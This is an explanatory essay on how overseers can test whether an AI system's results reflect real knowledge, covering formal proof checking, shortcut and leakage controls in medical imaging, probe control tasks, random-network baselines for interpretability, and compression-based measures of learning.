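The kernel checks that the proof proves the statement, but it can't check that the statement is the one people intended. Xena illustrates this with two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

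This mistake is harmless in one respect, because no proof of a false statement will compile. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If the writer had required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true simply because no numbers meet the condition, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

A mathematician who knows Lean would spot either mistake at once in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest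 evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

This is less circular than it sounds, because if a definition had garbled one of the exceptional groups, the list would probably have been incomplete and the theorem false, so the proof would have failed. But only a reader who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean can rule out an error that makes it easier to prove. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

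### Finding out why a certified result is true

Nobody needs to understand why the Jacobian counterexample works to check it. At first it looked like an enormous coincidence, but mathematicians have since worked out much of the reason. In Tao's version, the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, with the other two making up the quadratic. Three inputs therefore give the same cubic. The three points in the check correspond to the cubic t(s − t/2)(s + t/2), each with a different factor as the linear polynomial.

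Nearby inputs still have different outputs, because as long as the linear polynomial and the quadratic share no root, it stays clear which root belongs to which polynomial after a small change to the cubic. The last step is to cut the construction down to three dimensions so that the inputs form ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify by calculation that the right cut works, but he admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

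People can also rework a machine's proof into something simpler. 3SUM, the problem of finding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, has a textbook method that takes about n² steps for n numbers. Textbook methods for a related problem, finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, take about n³ steps. Computer scientists widely believed that nobody could lower either exponent. A two-year-old draft published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) cites the many attempts as a reason for this belief, but adds that they are not mathematical evidence.

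*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproves this belief by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1 percent smaller than n², and the constants this comparison omits are enormous, so nobody will use the algorithm as it stands. The result matters because researchers had used the two assumptions as evidence that many other problems were hard.

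An internal Claude model found the algorithm while working on a different task from an Anthropic employee, which was to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The session produced 16 million tokens of output with no human input. Earlier researchers had shown that both problems reduce to one about sets. Given many sets drawn from a small pool of items, and a list of pairs of sets, the task is to find which listed pairs have an item in common. The older approaches either compare the listed pairs one by one or use fast matrix multiplication, which covers every possible pair, listed or not. The new algorithm uses a multiplication method from 1982 that splits the job into smaller and smaller jobs, but it skips the jobs that aren't needed for any listed pair. Because the listed pairs share many of the small jobs, this saves enough work to beat both older approaches.

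Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other multiplication methods, without success. They replaced one part of the model's argument with known results, rewrote the rest for non-experts, and extended it to a case where the pairs arrive one at a time. They left out slightly faster versions that were much more complicated. Claude then checked the finished paper's main results in Lean. People needed the rewriting to see which part of the argument was essential and where else they might use it, but a formal check of the original could have established that the model had found something real.

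A result can be certified well before people understand it. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes another standard assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, about how long it takes to solve a basic kind of logic puzzle. The proof has a formal version in Lean, but the paper's web page is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". OpenAI had just announced its own refutation. Within days, two researchers had posted simpler proofs, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a further simplification a month later.

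### One find or a general method

A certificate proves a result equally well whether the system has a general method or stumbled on that one result. The Jacobian counterexample leaves the two-dimensional case open and is no evidence that Fable could settle it.

More results make the evidence stronger. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, or 9 percent. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63 percent of those as fully solved, or about 6 percent of all the problems. A system with no real knowledge would almost never produce a valid proof of an open problem, so even 6 percent is far above the baseline. The results were also not mostly lucky examples, since only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples.

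The same figures also mean that the model would probably fail on the next problem of this kind. An overseer would want to know what it did with the other 3,600 or so problems, especially how often it produced a convincing but wrong proof. The published material is little help with this, because OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

### Fields without proofs

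Most knowledge is not in a form that Lean can check. Even in mathematics, machine learning has guided people to conjectures that they then had to prove themselves. *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, a post by the company noze, lists some other areas with comparable checkers, including code with tests, formally verified circuits and simulations constrained by conservation laws. These checks vary in strength. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried, and a weather simulation can conserve energy and still make wrong predictions.

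In empirical work, a proof can connect a conclusion to its assumptions but can't establish that the assumptions fit the world. Lean could verify that a dose follows from a model of how the body absorbs a drug, but only testing it on patients can show whether the model is right. When a network predicts which seeds will sprout, there is nothing to prove, so the overseer has to go back to counting correct answers on new photographs, where the blue tray is still a concern.

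## Ruling out shortcuts, leaked answers and patterns found in noise

An overseer could erase the seeds from the photographs and run the test again to find out whether the seed network had learned only to recognize the blue tray. If the network still got 120 out of 200 right, its score did not depend on the seeds.

Erasing the seeds is a control, a version of the test without the thing of interest. A control shows what result to expect when there is nothing to find, and that result is often better than chance. A network can beat chance by using a shortcut, a cue like the tray that predicts the answer in the data at hand but is unrelated to the thing of interest. It can also beat chance because it saw the answers in training. And people who look inside a network with a flexible enough tool can find patterns even if the network has learned nothing.

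### Race in chest X-rays

Radiologists widely assumed that an X-ray doesn't reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. They define race as a social and legal category, not a biological one. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random patient from the group in question higher than a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

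On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images, the networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98. Radiologists perform at chance on this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, a report on removing identifying details from medical images.

Luck could not explain this, because the datasets were so large that every p-value would have been below 0.001. Gichoya and colleagues therefore left p-values out and looked for ordinary factors that might reveal race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Among patients with a similar body-mass index, the networks still had AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99. To remove information about bone density, the team clipped the brightest parts of the images, which made little difference.

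The team then degraded the images. One filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture, and the networks still recognized race after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did slightly better than chance. They usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

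A signal this hard to remove can't come from a marker in one corner, but it could still come from how the images were made rather than from anatomy. If technicians exposed or processed the images of different groups differently, the difference could affect every part of the image and survive a filter that removes all recognizable anatomy. Gichoya and colleagues had some evidence against this, because networks trained on images from a single location and type of equipment still recognized race. They also pointed out that two of the hospitals had imaged all their patients by the same process, "presumably independently of race".

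William Lotter tested that presumption in *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-rays* (2024). Using two public collections of chest X-rays, he found that the settings used to take and process an image influence the predictions of networks trained to recognize race. This influence partly reflected differences between groups in the original clinical data. The images therefore contain information about recorded race, and much of it carries over to other hospitals, but it is unclear how much of it comes from patients' bodies.

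### Beer drinking in knee X-rays

In *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling trained simple networks on a deliberately absurd task, predicting from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The networks had evidently picked up differences that correlate with diet, such as which clinic or equipment had produced the image.

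*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on misleading language about AI, notes that the bean network also produced spurious saliency maps. Saliency maps are heat maps of the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. They look like explanations, so they can make a shortcut more convincing. The article goes too far when it adds that the task should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding. If men drink more beer than women and have larger knees, a network that could infer sex from an image of a knee would predict beer drinking better than chance at every clinic. It would have learned something real, but about sex rather than beer, and people would already have known it.

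How plausible a result sounds isn't much help in judging whether it's real, so an overseer needs checks that don't depend on it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions networks that predict patients' pain from knee X-rays, which sounds reasonable. Recognizing race from a chest X-ray sounded about as unreasonable as recognizing beer drinkers from knee X-rays, yet it worked at other hospitals.

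### Other hospitals, matched cases and later dates

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 patients, and 400 have pneumonia at the first but only 50 at the second. A network that recognizes only the hospital gives every patient from the first a high score and every patient from the second a low one. Its AUC across all 2,000 patients is about 0.75, even though it has learned nothing about lungs. Within either hospital, or at a third one, its AUC would be 0.5. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes pneumonia and COVID-19 models that had learned where the images came from.

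Testing a network at another hospital doesn't catch a shortcut that also works there. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, and *SHORTKIT-ML* lists drains among the cues that networks have used in place of the disease. A network that relies on drains could pass the test at the second hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. An overseer can catch this by holding the cue constant, in this case by testing only on patients without a drain.

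Gichoya and colleagues did the same when they compared patients with a similar body-mass index. This is a stronger check than predicting race from body-mass index alone, because a network might extract much more information about body build from an image than a single number contains. Both checks cover only factors that somebody has thought of and recorded.

Ideally, the overseer would compare two cases that differ in only one respect. Few real patients come in such pairs, so *RoentMod* generates them by adding a disease to a copy of an X-ray without findings. Adding one disease also raised existing models' estimates for others. This suggests that the models treat one disease as a cue for another, unless the generator also changed something else in the image.

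Covering part of a medical image tests for shortcuts in the same way as erasing the seeds. *Mask of Truth* reports that this gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. The scores showed no sign of a shortcut in detecting glaucoma from photographs of the back of the eye, but this doesn't prove there was none, because a network may look at the right region and still use the wrong feature in it.

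Leaked answers require a different check. Suppose a system has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions on a two-choice test and guesses the rest. It will get 20 percent right from memory and another 40 percent by luck. The total of 60 percent equals the seed network's score, and with 200 questions the p-value would also be the same. On questions about events after the system's training ended, its score would fall to 50 percent. BrainBench could not use this check because the abstracts and the models were both from around 2023.

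A publication date after the system's training doesn't rule out a leak, because someone may have posted the result online long before the journal published it. New questions may also be harder, so a drop in the score is better evidence of a leak if people or other systems do equally well on the old and new questions. Using later questions doesn't rule out a shortcut either, since next year's good seeds may also be on a blue tray.

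Medical images can leak answers when the same patient appears in both the training and test sets. One of the collections that Gichoya and colleagues used has 228,915 images of 53,073 patients, an average of more than four each. If a researcher split such a collection by image, many patients would end up in both sets, and a network that recognized a patient could repeat the label it had learned. Keeping all of a patient's images in the same set prevents this.

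### Probes that learn the task themselves

An overseer who can read a network's activations can train a probe on them, but probes have a similar problem. A powerful probe can learn the task itself, so its success may reveal little about the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to tell whether a word was a noun, a verb or another part of speech.

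Suppose a text contains the words "the", "small", "cat" and "sleeps", whose real labels are article, adjective, noun and verb. For the control task, the experimenter assigns each word a random label, perhaps "verb" for "the" and "article" for "cat", and uses it wherever that word occurs. No fact about language connects the words to these labels, so a probe has to memorize them.

Two probes might each get 970 real labels right in a test text of 1,000 words, while the first gets 930 random labels right and the second gets 710. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores in percentage points, which is 4 for the first probe and 26 for the second. The first probe is so good at memorising that its score on the real labels is little evidence about ELMo. The second could not have scored nearly as well on the real labels by memory alone.

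Hewitt and Liang obtained almost these figures. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 percent on the real task and 92.8 percent on the control, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the first probe's selectivity (the gap between its two scores) from 4.5 to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it didn't reliably help.

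They also used a linear probe to compare two of ELMo's layers with an untrained layer that received the same word vectors.

| Layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Hewitt and Liang think the second layer had learned more about parts of speech than accuracy alone suggests. A probe was barely more accurate on it than on an untrained layer. But the word the network has just read is harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe that does equally well there must rely more on something the network has worked out.

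*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. If that were true, a probe should learn the task equally well from any representation. The table above supports the objection, since control scores range from 65.2 to 75.7 percent with the same type of probe. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can recognize individual words. The paper's own method, which probes a model by prompting it, scored 74.48 percent on a control task and would have counted as the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

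High selectivity doesn't show that the network learned the property, since even the untrained layer had a selectivity of 20.6. It may still show that the representation genuinely encodes the property, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says.

Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on language models' hidden states during step-by-step reasoning to predict whether transplanting a given state will recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognizing only how far the reasoning had got. One control therefore works as a matched-case test, shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and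 0.263 in the other.

### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. If an analyst tests 10,000 small blocks of brain and accepts any p-value below 0.05, about 500 will pass by chance. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The correction for searching through many candidates can also be expressed in bits.

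*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that people who study the insides of networks often make similar mistakes. Its example is BERT, another early language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. Some of the model's activations still correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive or negative, and a probe could predict the review's sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it wasn't due to chance. A random layer mixes up its inputs but doesn't erase them, so traces of words like "awful" can get through.

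The paper's solution is to train the same kind of probe on many randomised copies of the network. If there are B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under 0.05. The researchers used 100, which allows values down to about 0.01.

In the film-review test, every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none passed the comparison with the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The third test used Pythia, a family of language models built for research, and measured how well a probe could place cities and other locations on the map. The model's initial word vectors accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. After passing through random layers, they still accounted for about 38 percent. The last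 trained layers beat the random ones by around 25 standard deviations, so training had clearly added something.

Comparing a network with guessing shows whether the information is present. To tell whether the system has learned something, an overseer needs to compare it with random copies, which shows whether training put the information there or made it easier to read. Many published results report only the comparison with guessing. A layer that fails the comparison with random copies may still contain the information, according to the paper.

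Some people would rather judge an explanation by its usefulness than by statistical tests, but the paper argues that a benchmark of usefulness without a proper baseline can also produce false positives like the dead salmon result. It also describes a problem that no baseline solves. Suppose two parts of a network, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on whenever either of them is on. A researcher who disables B will conclude that A carries the input to the output, and one who disables A will conclude that B does. This matters less for an existence claim, because both researchers are right that the network passes the input on and disagree only about how.

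### Features found in random networks

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labels, so they might find concepts that people don't have. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It might rewrite one list as 2.1 times direction 17 plus 0.8 times direction 4,302. A common version is trained to minimise

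‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|,

where x is the original list, x̂ is the rewritten one, zⱼ is the amount of direction j, and λ sets the penalty for using many directions. Researchers call the directions features and hope that each stands for one concept.

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, so language models usually check whether they are interpretable. One model reads passages in which a feature is active and describes what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. If the predictions are accurate, the feature counts as interpretable.

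Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. Features from the random copies scored about as well on automated interpretability as features from the trained models, especially in the larger models. To check that features could score badly, they also gave a trained model a different random vector each time the same word occurred, and the score dropped nearly to chance.

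Even a random network preserves much of the structure of its input, and an SAE may be describing that structure correctly, so Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAE features are meaningless. They also found that features responded to an increasing variety of words in later layers of the trained models, but stayed tied to one word or a few in the random copies. The usual scores miss this difference. SAEs did better in some earlier comparisons. Interpretability scores separated trained from random models when the models had only one layer, and SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones.

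Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged but gave the SAE random directions, which training could change only slightly. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They did just as well at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72), for instance making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language.

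"Only slightly" understates the movement allowed, since each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. When the team fixed the directions completely, the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE could reproduce fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell to about 0.6. Learning the directions therefore does help, but some of the standard scores barely reflect it.

The same team also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much rarer than others. All four SAE designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Korznikov and colleagues use these results to criticize how people evaluate SAEs, not to reject SAEs themselves. For an overseer, the results mean that a convincing description of a feature is weak evidence that the network has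 learned the concept described.

### Features that come back and features that don't

Another way to check a feature is to retrain the SAE from a different random seed, the number that determines its starting weights. A feature that was an accident of the starting weights should not reappear. This tests the SAE while leaving the network unchanged, so it differs from checking whether separately built models agree.

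In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. The two SAEs shared only 42 percent of their features for a small Pythia model and 30 percent for the larger Llama 3 8B. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of features still appeared in only one. Some of these had excellent descriptions, so a single run misses interpretable features that another run would find.

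Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reply that much better consistency is possible with the right design. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between paired features in TopK SAEs, which allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once. This can't be compared directly with the 30 percent figure, which is the share of pairs above a similarity threshold. If 60 percent of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.53, the average would also be 0.80, with 40 percent of features unmatched. The two teams do disagree about the design, since Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent than an older type, while Song and colleagues found them more consistent in a test with artificial data.

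In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also had more superficial descriptions, with 38.9 percent mentioning part of a word, compared with 11.3 percent for the stable features.

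Together, the unstable features still covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Two SAEs may divide up one region along different directions, just as a surveyor can describe positions in the same field by distances north and east or by distances northeast and northwest. If a feature fails to reappear, that is evidence against that particular direction, but not against there being some structure in the region.

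Finding the same feature again after retraining the SAE with a new seed does not show that the network learned it in training. SAEs trained repeatedly on a random network might well keep finding features for the same common words. An overseer who wants to show that the network's training produced a feature therefore needs to check both that it reappears with a new SAE seed and that it is absent when an SAE is trained on a randomised copy of the network.

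### Wrong baselines for an undeciphered script

A dispute over the Indus inscriptions shows how much can depend on the baseline. The Indus civilization, which flourished more than 4,000 years ago in what is now Pakistan and northwest India, left thousands of these inscriptions, typically about five signs long. Nobody can read them, and scholars disagree about whether the signs encode a language.

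In *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script* (2009), Rao and colleagues measured the conditional entropy of the signs, which is the average uncertainty about the next sign for someone who knows the current one:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x).

Conditional entropy is 0 if each sign always has the same successor, and 1 bit if two successors are equally likely after every sign. The conditional entropy of the Indus signs fell within the range of several languages, including Sumerian, Old Tamil and English. It was far from that of two kinds of non-linguistic sequence, one with signs in almost any order and one with signs in a nearly fixed order.

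Richard Sproat, a computational linguist, objected in 2010 that both of these comparison sets were artificial. Rao and colleagues had generated them to represent extremes, and real non-linguistic symbols don't have to behave like either. For example, suppose someone repeatedly picks one of four signs at random, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, ignoring earlier picks. The conditional entropy is 1.75 bits, between the minimum of 0 and the maximum of 2, although the sequence has no grammar. So a value between the extremes is expected from a language, but also from many other things.

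Rao and colleagues replied that they had offered the entropy as one piece of evidence, never as proof. In their view, it made a linguistic script more likely when combined with other features of the inscriptions. How much it adds depends on how often real non-linguistic systems have similar values, which the team's artificial sets could not show.

Sproat later collected the missing data for *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (2014). It included real sequences of symbols that don't encode language, such as the carvings on totem poles and the icons in weather forecasts. Entropy measures did not reliably separate these from writing. The original comparison had shown that the Indus signs are neither random nor rigidly ordered, but sequences of weather icons also have this property.

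## Measuring knowledge by compression

Rao and colleagues used entropy to measure how hard the next Indus sign was to predict. An overseer can use the same unit, the bit, to measure how much an opaque system's predictions would shorten a message listing the right answers. If luck can't explain the reduction, the system has found a pattern that is real by Dennett's criterion, whether or not anyone can state it.

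### Why prediction and compression are the same thing

Suppose someone sends a daily weather report from a place where it is sunny half the time, cloudy a quarter of the time, and rainy or snowy an eighth of the time each. They could write 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the reader can tell where each one ends. Sun costs one bit, cloud costs two, and rain and snow cost three. In every case, an outcome with probability p costs

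log₂(1/p) bits.

Most probabilities don't convert to a whole number of bits, but a sender who encodes a long series all at once can come within about one bit of the total that the probabilities imply. Code lengths also convert back to probabilities, so a three-bit codeword amounts to a forecast of 1/8. Finding a shorter code for the series is therefore equivalent to predicting it better.

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions, always assigns 80 percent probability to one answer, and is right 80 percent of the time. Encoding the correct answer takes log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322 bits when the system is right and log₂(1/0.2) = 2.322 bits when it is wrong. The average is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits. With coin-flip guesses, each answer takes one bit, so the system saves 0.278 bits per question, or about 28 bits in 100 questions.

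If the same system assigned 99 percent probability to each of its answers, each mistake would add 6.6 bits and the average would rise to 1.34 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit scored by a forecaster who always says 50 percent. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes less and would still rank the system above that forecaster.

### How much luck can save

A code can't make every message short. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 coin tosses, and at most 2¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ of them can have codewords that save k bits or more. If the tosses are pure noise, the probability of saving at least k bits is therefore at most

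2⁻ᵏ.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this turns compressibility into a statistical test of whether data are random. For the system that saved 27.8 bits, the bound is about 1 in 234 million. The exact probability of guessing at least 80 out of 100 is smaller, about 1 in 1.8 billion. The bound is cautious because it holds for any prediction method fixed before the answers arrive, including one that nobody understands.

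If nine in ten seeds sprout, a code based on predicting "90 percent" every time uses only 0.469 bits per seed on average. The overseer should measure a system's savings from that baseline, and the same bound then applies.

Searching through many patterns reduces the saving, because the message must also include which pattern was used. If an analyst tries a million candidate patterns on the 100 answers and reports the best, identifying it takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. That leaves about 8 of the 28 bits, and luck would produce a saving that large at most 1 time in 234.

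Identifying one of the 10,000 blocks of brain searched in the dead salmon case would take about 13 bits. The seed network that got 120 out of 200 right would save 5.8 bits if it always gave its answer a probability of 60 percent. If its developer had trained 100 networks and reported only the best, identifying that one would take 6.6 bits, more than the network saved, so no evidence would be left.

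Analysts may give a favourite hypothesis a shorter name than the others if they choose the names before looking at the data. They also have to count every hypothesis they tried and dropped, and an outsider rarely knows how many there were.

### Why the model's own length counts

It is hard to say how many candidates someone has searched when the model is a network with millions of adjustable weights. A more general solution is to describe the model itself and count the bits. Jorma Rissanen introduced this idea in 1978 as the minimum description length principle. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), it holds that the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation. The simplest version is the two-part code,

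L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x|H),

where x is the data, H is a model, L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and P(x|H) is the probability that it gives to the data. The analyst picks the model with the smallest total.

If we didn't count L(H), the length of the model, the best model would be a list of the right answers. It would give the data a probability of 1, so encoding the data would take no bits beyond the list itself. But the list would be as long as the data, so counting its length removes the apparent compression.

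More data can justify a more complicated model. Suppose a 20-bit rule predicts 1,000 labels with 80 percent accuracy and a 400-bit rule predicts them with 90 percent accuracy. Including the bits needed to correct each rule's errors, the totals are 20 + 722 = 742 bits for the short rule and 400 + 469 = 869 bits for the long one, so the short rule compresses the labels better. With 10,000 labels and the same accuracies, the totals would be 7,239 and 5,090 bits, and the long rule would compress them better.

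A short model also comes with a guarantee about unseen cases. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, use a standard bound of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new cases exceeds the error rate on the n training cases by at most

√[(L(H) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

For 1,000 labels and a δ of 0.05, this comes to 9 percentage points for the 20-bit rule and 37 for the 400-bit rule. The short rule should therefore be right on at least 71 percent of new cases, and the long rule on at least 53 percent. The guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so it applies equally to a rule that relies on the blue tray.

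The two-part code works badly for neural networks if L(H) is the size of the file that stores the weights. A network with 100 million weights of 32 bits each takes up 3.2 billion bits, however little it has learned. Rounding the weights shrinks the file, but Qiu and colleagues point out that its size still grows with the number of weights. A network with billions of weights trained on only a few examples should compress to almost nothing, and rounding can't make it that small.

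### Predict, pay, learn, repeat

Prequential coding (from "predictive" and "sequential") avoids writing down the weights. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have photographs of 1,000 seeds. Half of the seeds sprouted, but only the sender knows which ones. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and agree on exactly how to train them.

The networks know nothing yet, so the sender transmits the first 100 labels at one bit each. Both sides then train their networks on those labels, which leaves the networks identical. The sender uses the improved predictions to encode the next 100 labels, both sides train again, and so on. Suppose the costs per label in the ten blocks are

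1.00, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.52, 0.47, 0.44, 0.42, 0.40 and 0.40 bits.

The total is 580 bits, compared with 1,000 for coin-flipping. By the bound above, the probability of saving 420 bits by luck is at most 2⁻⁴²⁰. The total needs no extra bits for the model, because the receiver ends up with the same trained network without being sent it. Learning the model instead added bits to the early blocks, when the predictions were poor.

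If both sides had started with the final network, the labels would have taken about 0.40 bits each, or 400 bits in total. The remaining 180 bits are an estimate of how much the network learned. On a graph of bits per label, they are the area between the curve and its final level.

If someone shuffles the labels among the photographs, every block takes about 1 bit per label to encode, so the total is about 1,000 bits and the area is about zero. The network may memorise the labels it has already seen, but that doesn't help it predict the next block. Memorising them may even push the total slightly above 1,000 bits, if the network makes confident predictions from patterns that don't continue.

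Shuffling doesn't expose a shortcut. If every good seed lay on a blue tray, a network might learn this from the first block and predict the rest almost perfectly. The total would be about 100 bits, a saving of 900, which is more than twice the saving from real knowledge of seeds. An overseer therefore still needs the controls that remove a suspected cue or hold it constant.

### Description-length probes

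The seed example measures what a new network can learn from photographs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures what an existing network represents by giving the sender and receiver that network's activations instead of the photographs. The sender transmits labels such as "noun" and "verb", and a probe trained on the labels sent so far predicts the next ones from the activations. If the activations already represent the labels in a form that is easy to extract, the probe learns quickly and the code is short.

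Voita and Titov tried this on ELMo with the real parts of speech and with the random labels of Hewitt and Liang's control task.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real labels | Code length, random labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
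| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the word vectors that ELMo takes as input, which don't yet reflect a word's neighbours, the probe was more accurate for the random labels than for the real ones. But the random labels took far more bits to encode, because the probe needed many more examples to learn them. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, while the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

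They also used a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. A weight that can vary without harming the predictions can be sent with only a few digits, and training removes units that add more bits than they save. The probe for the word vectors started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Training on the real labels left 33 and 49 units in these layers, compared with 214 and 137 for the random labels.

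Code length also separates a trained network from a random one more clearly than accuracy does. In a larger test on parts of speech, the trained first layer reached 97.8 percent accuracy and a random layer 95.7 percent, but their codes took 192 and 294 kilobits. The variational and prequential codes usually agreed. One exception was deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. For ELMo's second layer, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), while the prequential code was clearly shorter (55 against 65).

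Researchers still use these probes, for instance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). But *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that the result can depend on how many labels the researcher collects. In the paper's example, each case is a string of binary digits, labelled by whether a secret selection of the digits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the label with some errors added, and the other is the raw string.

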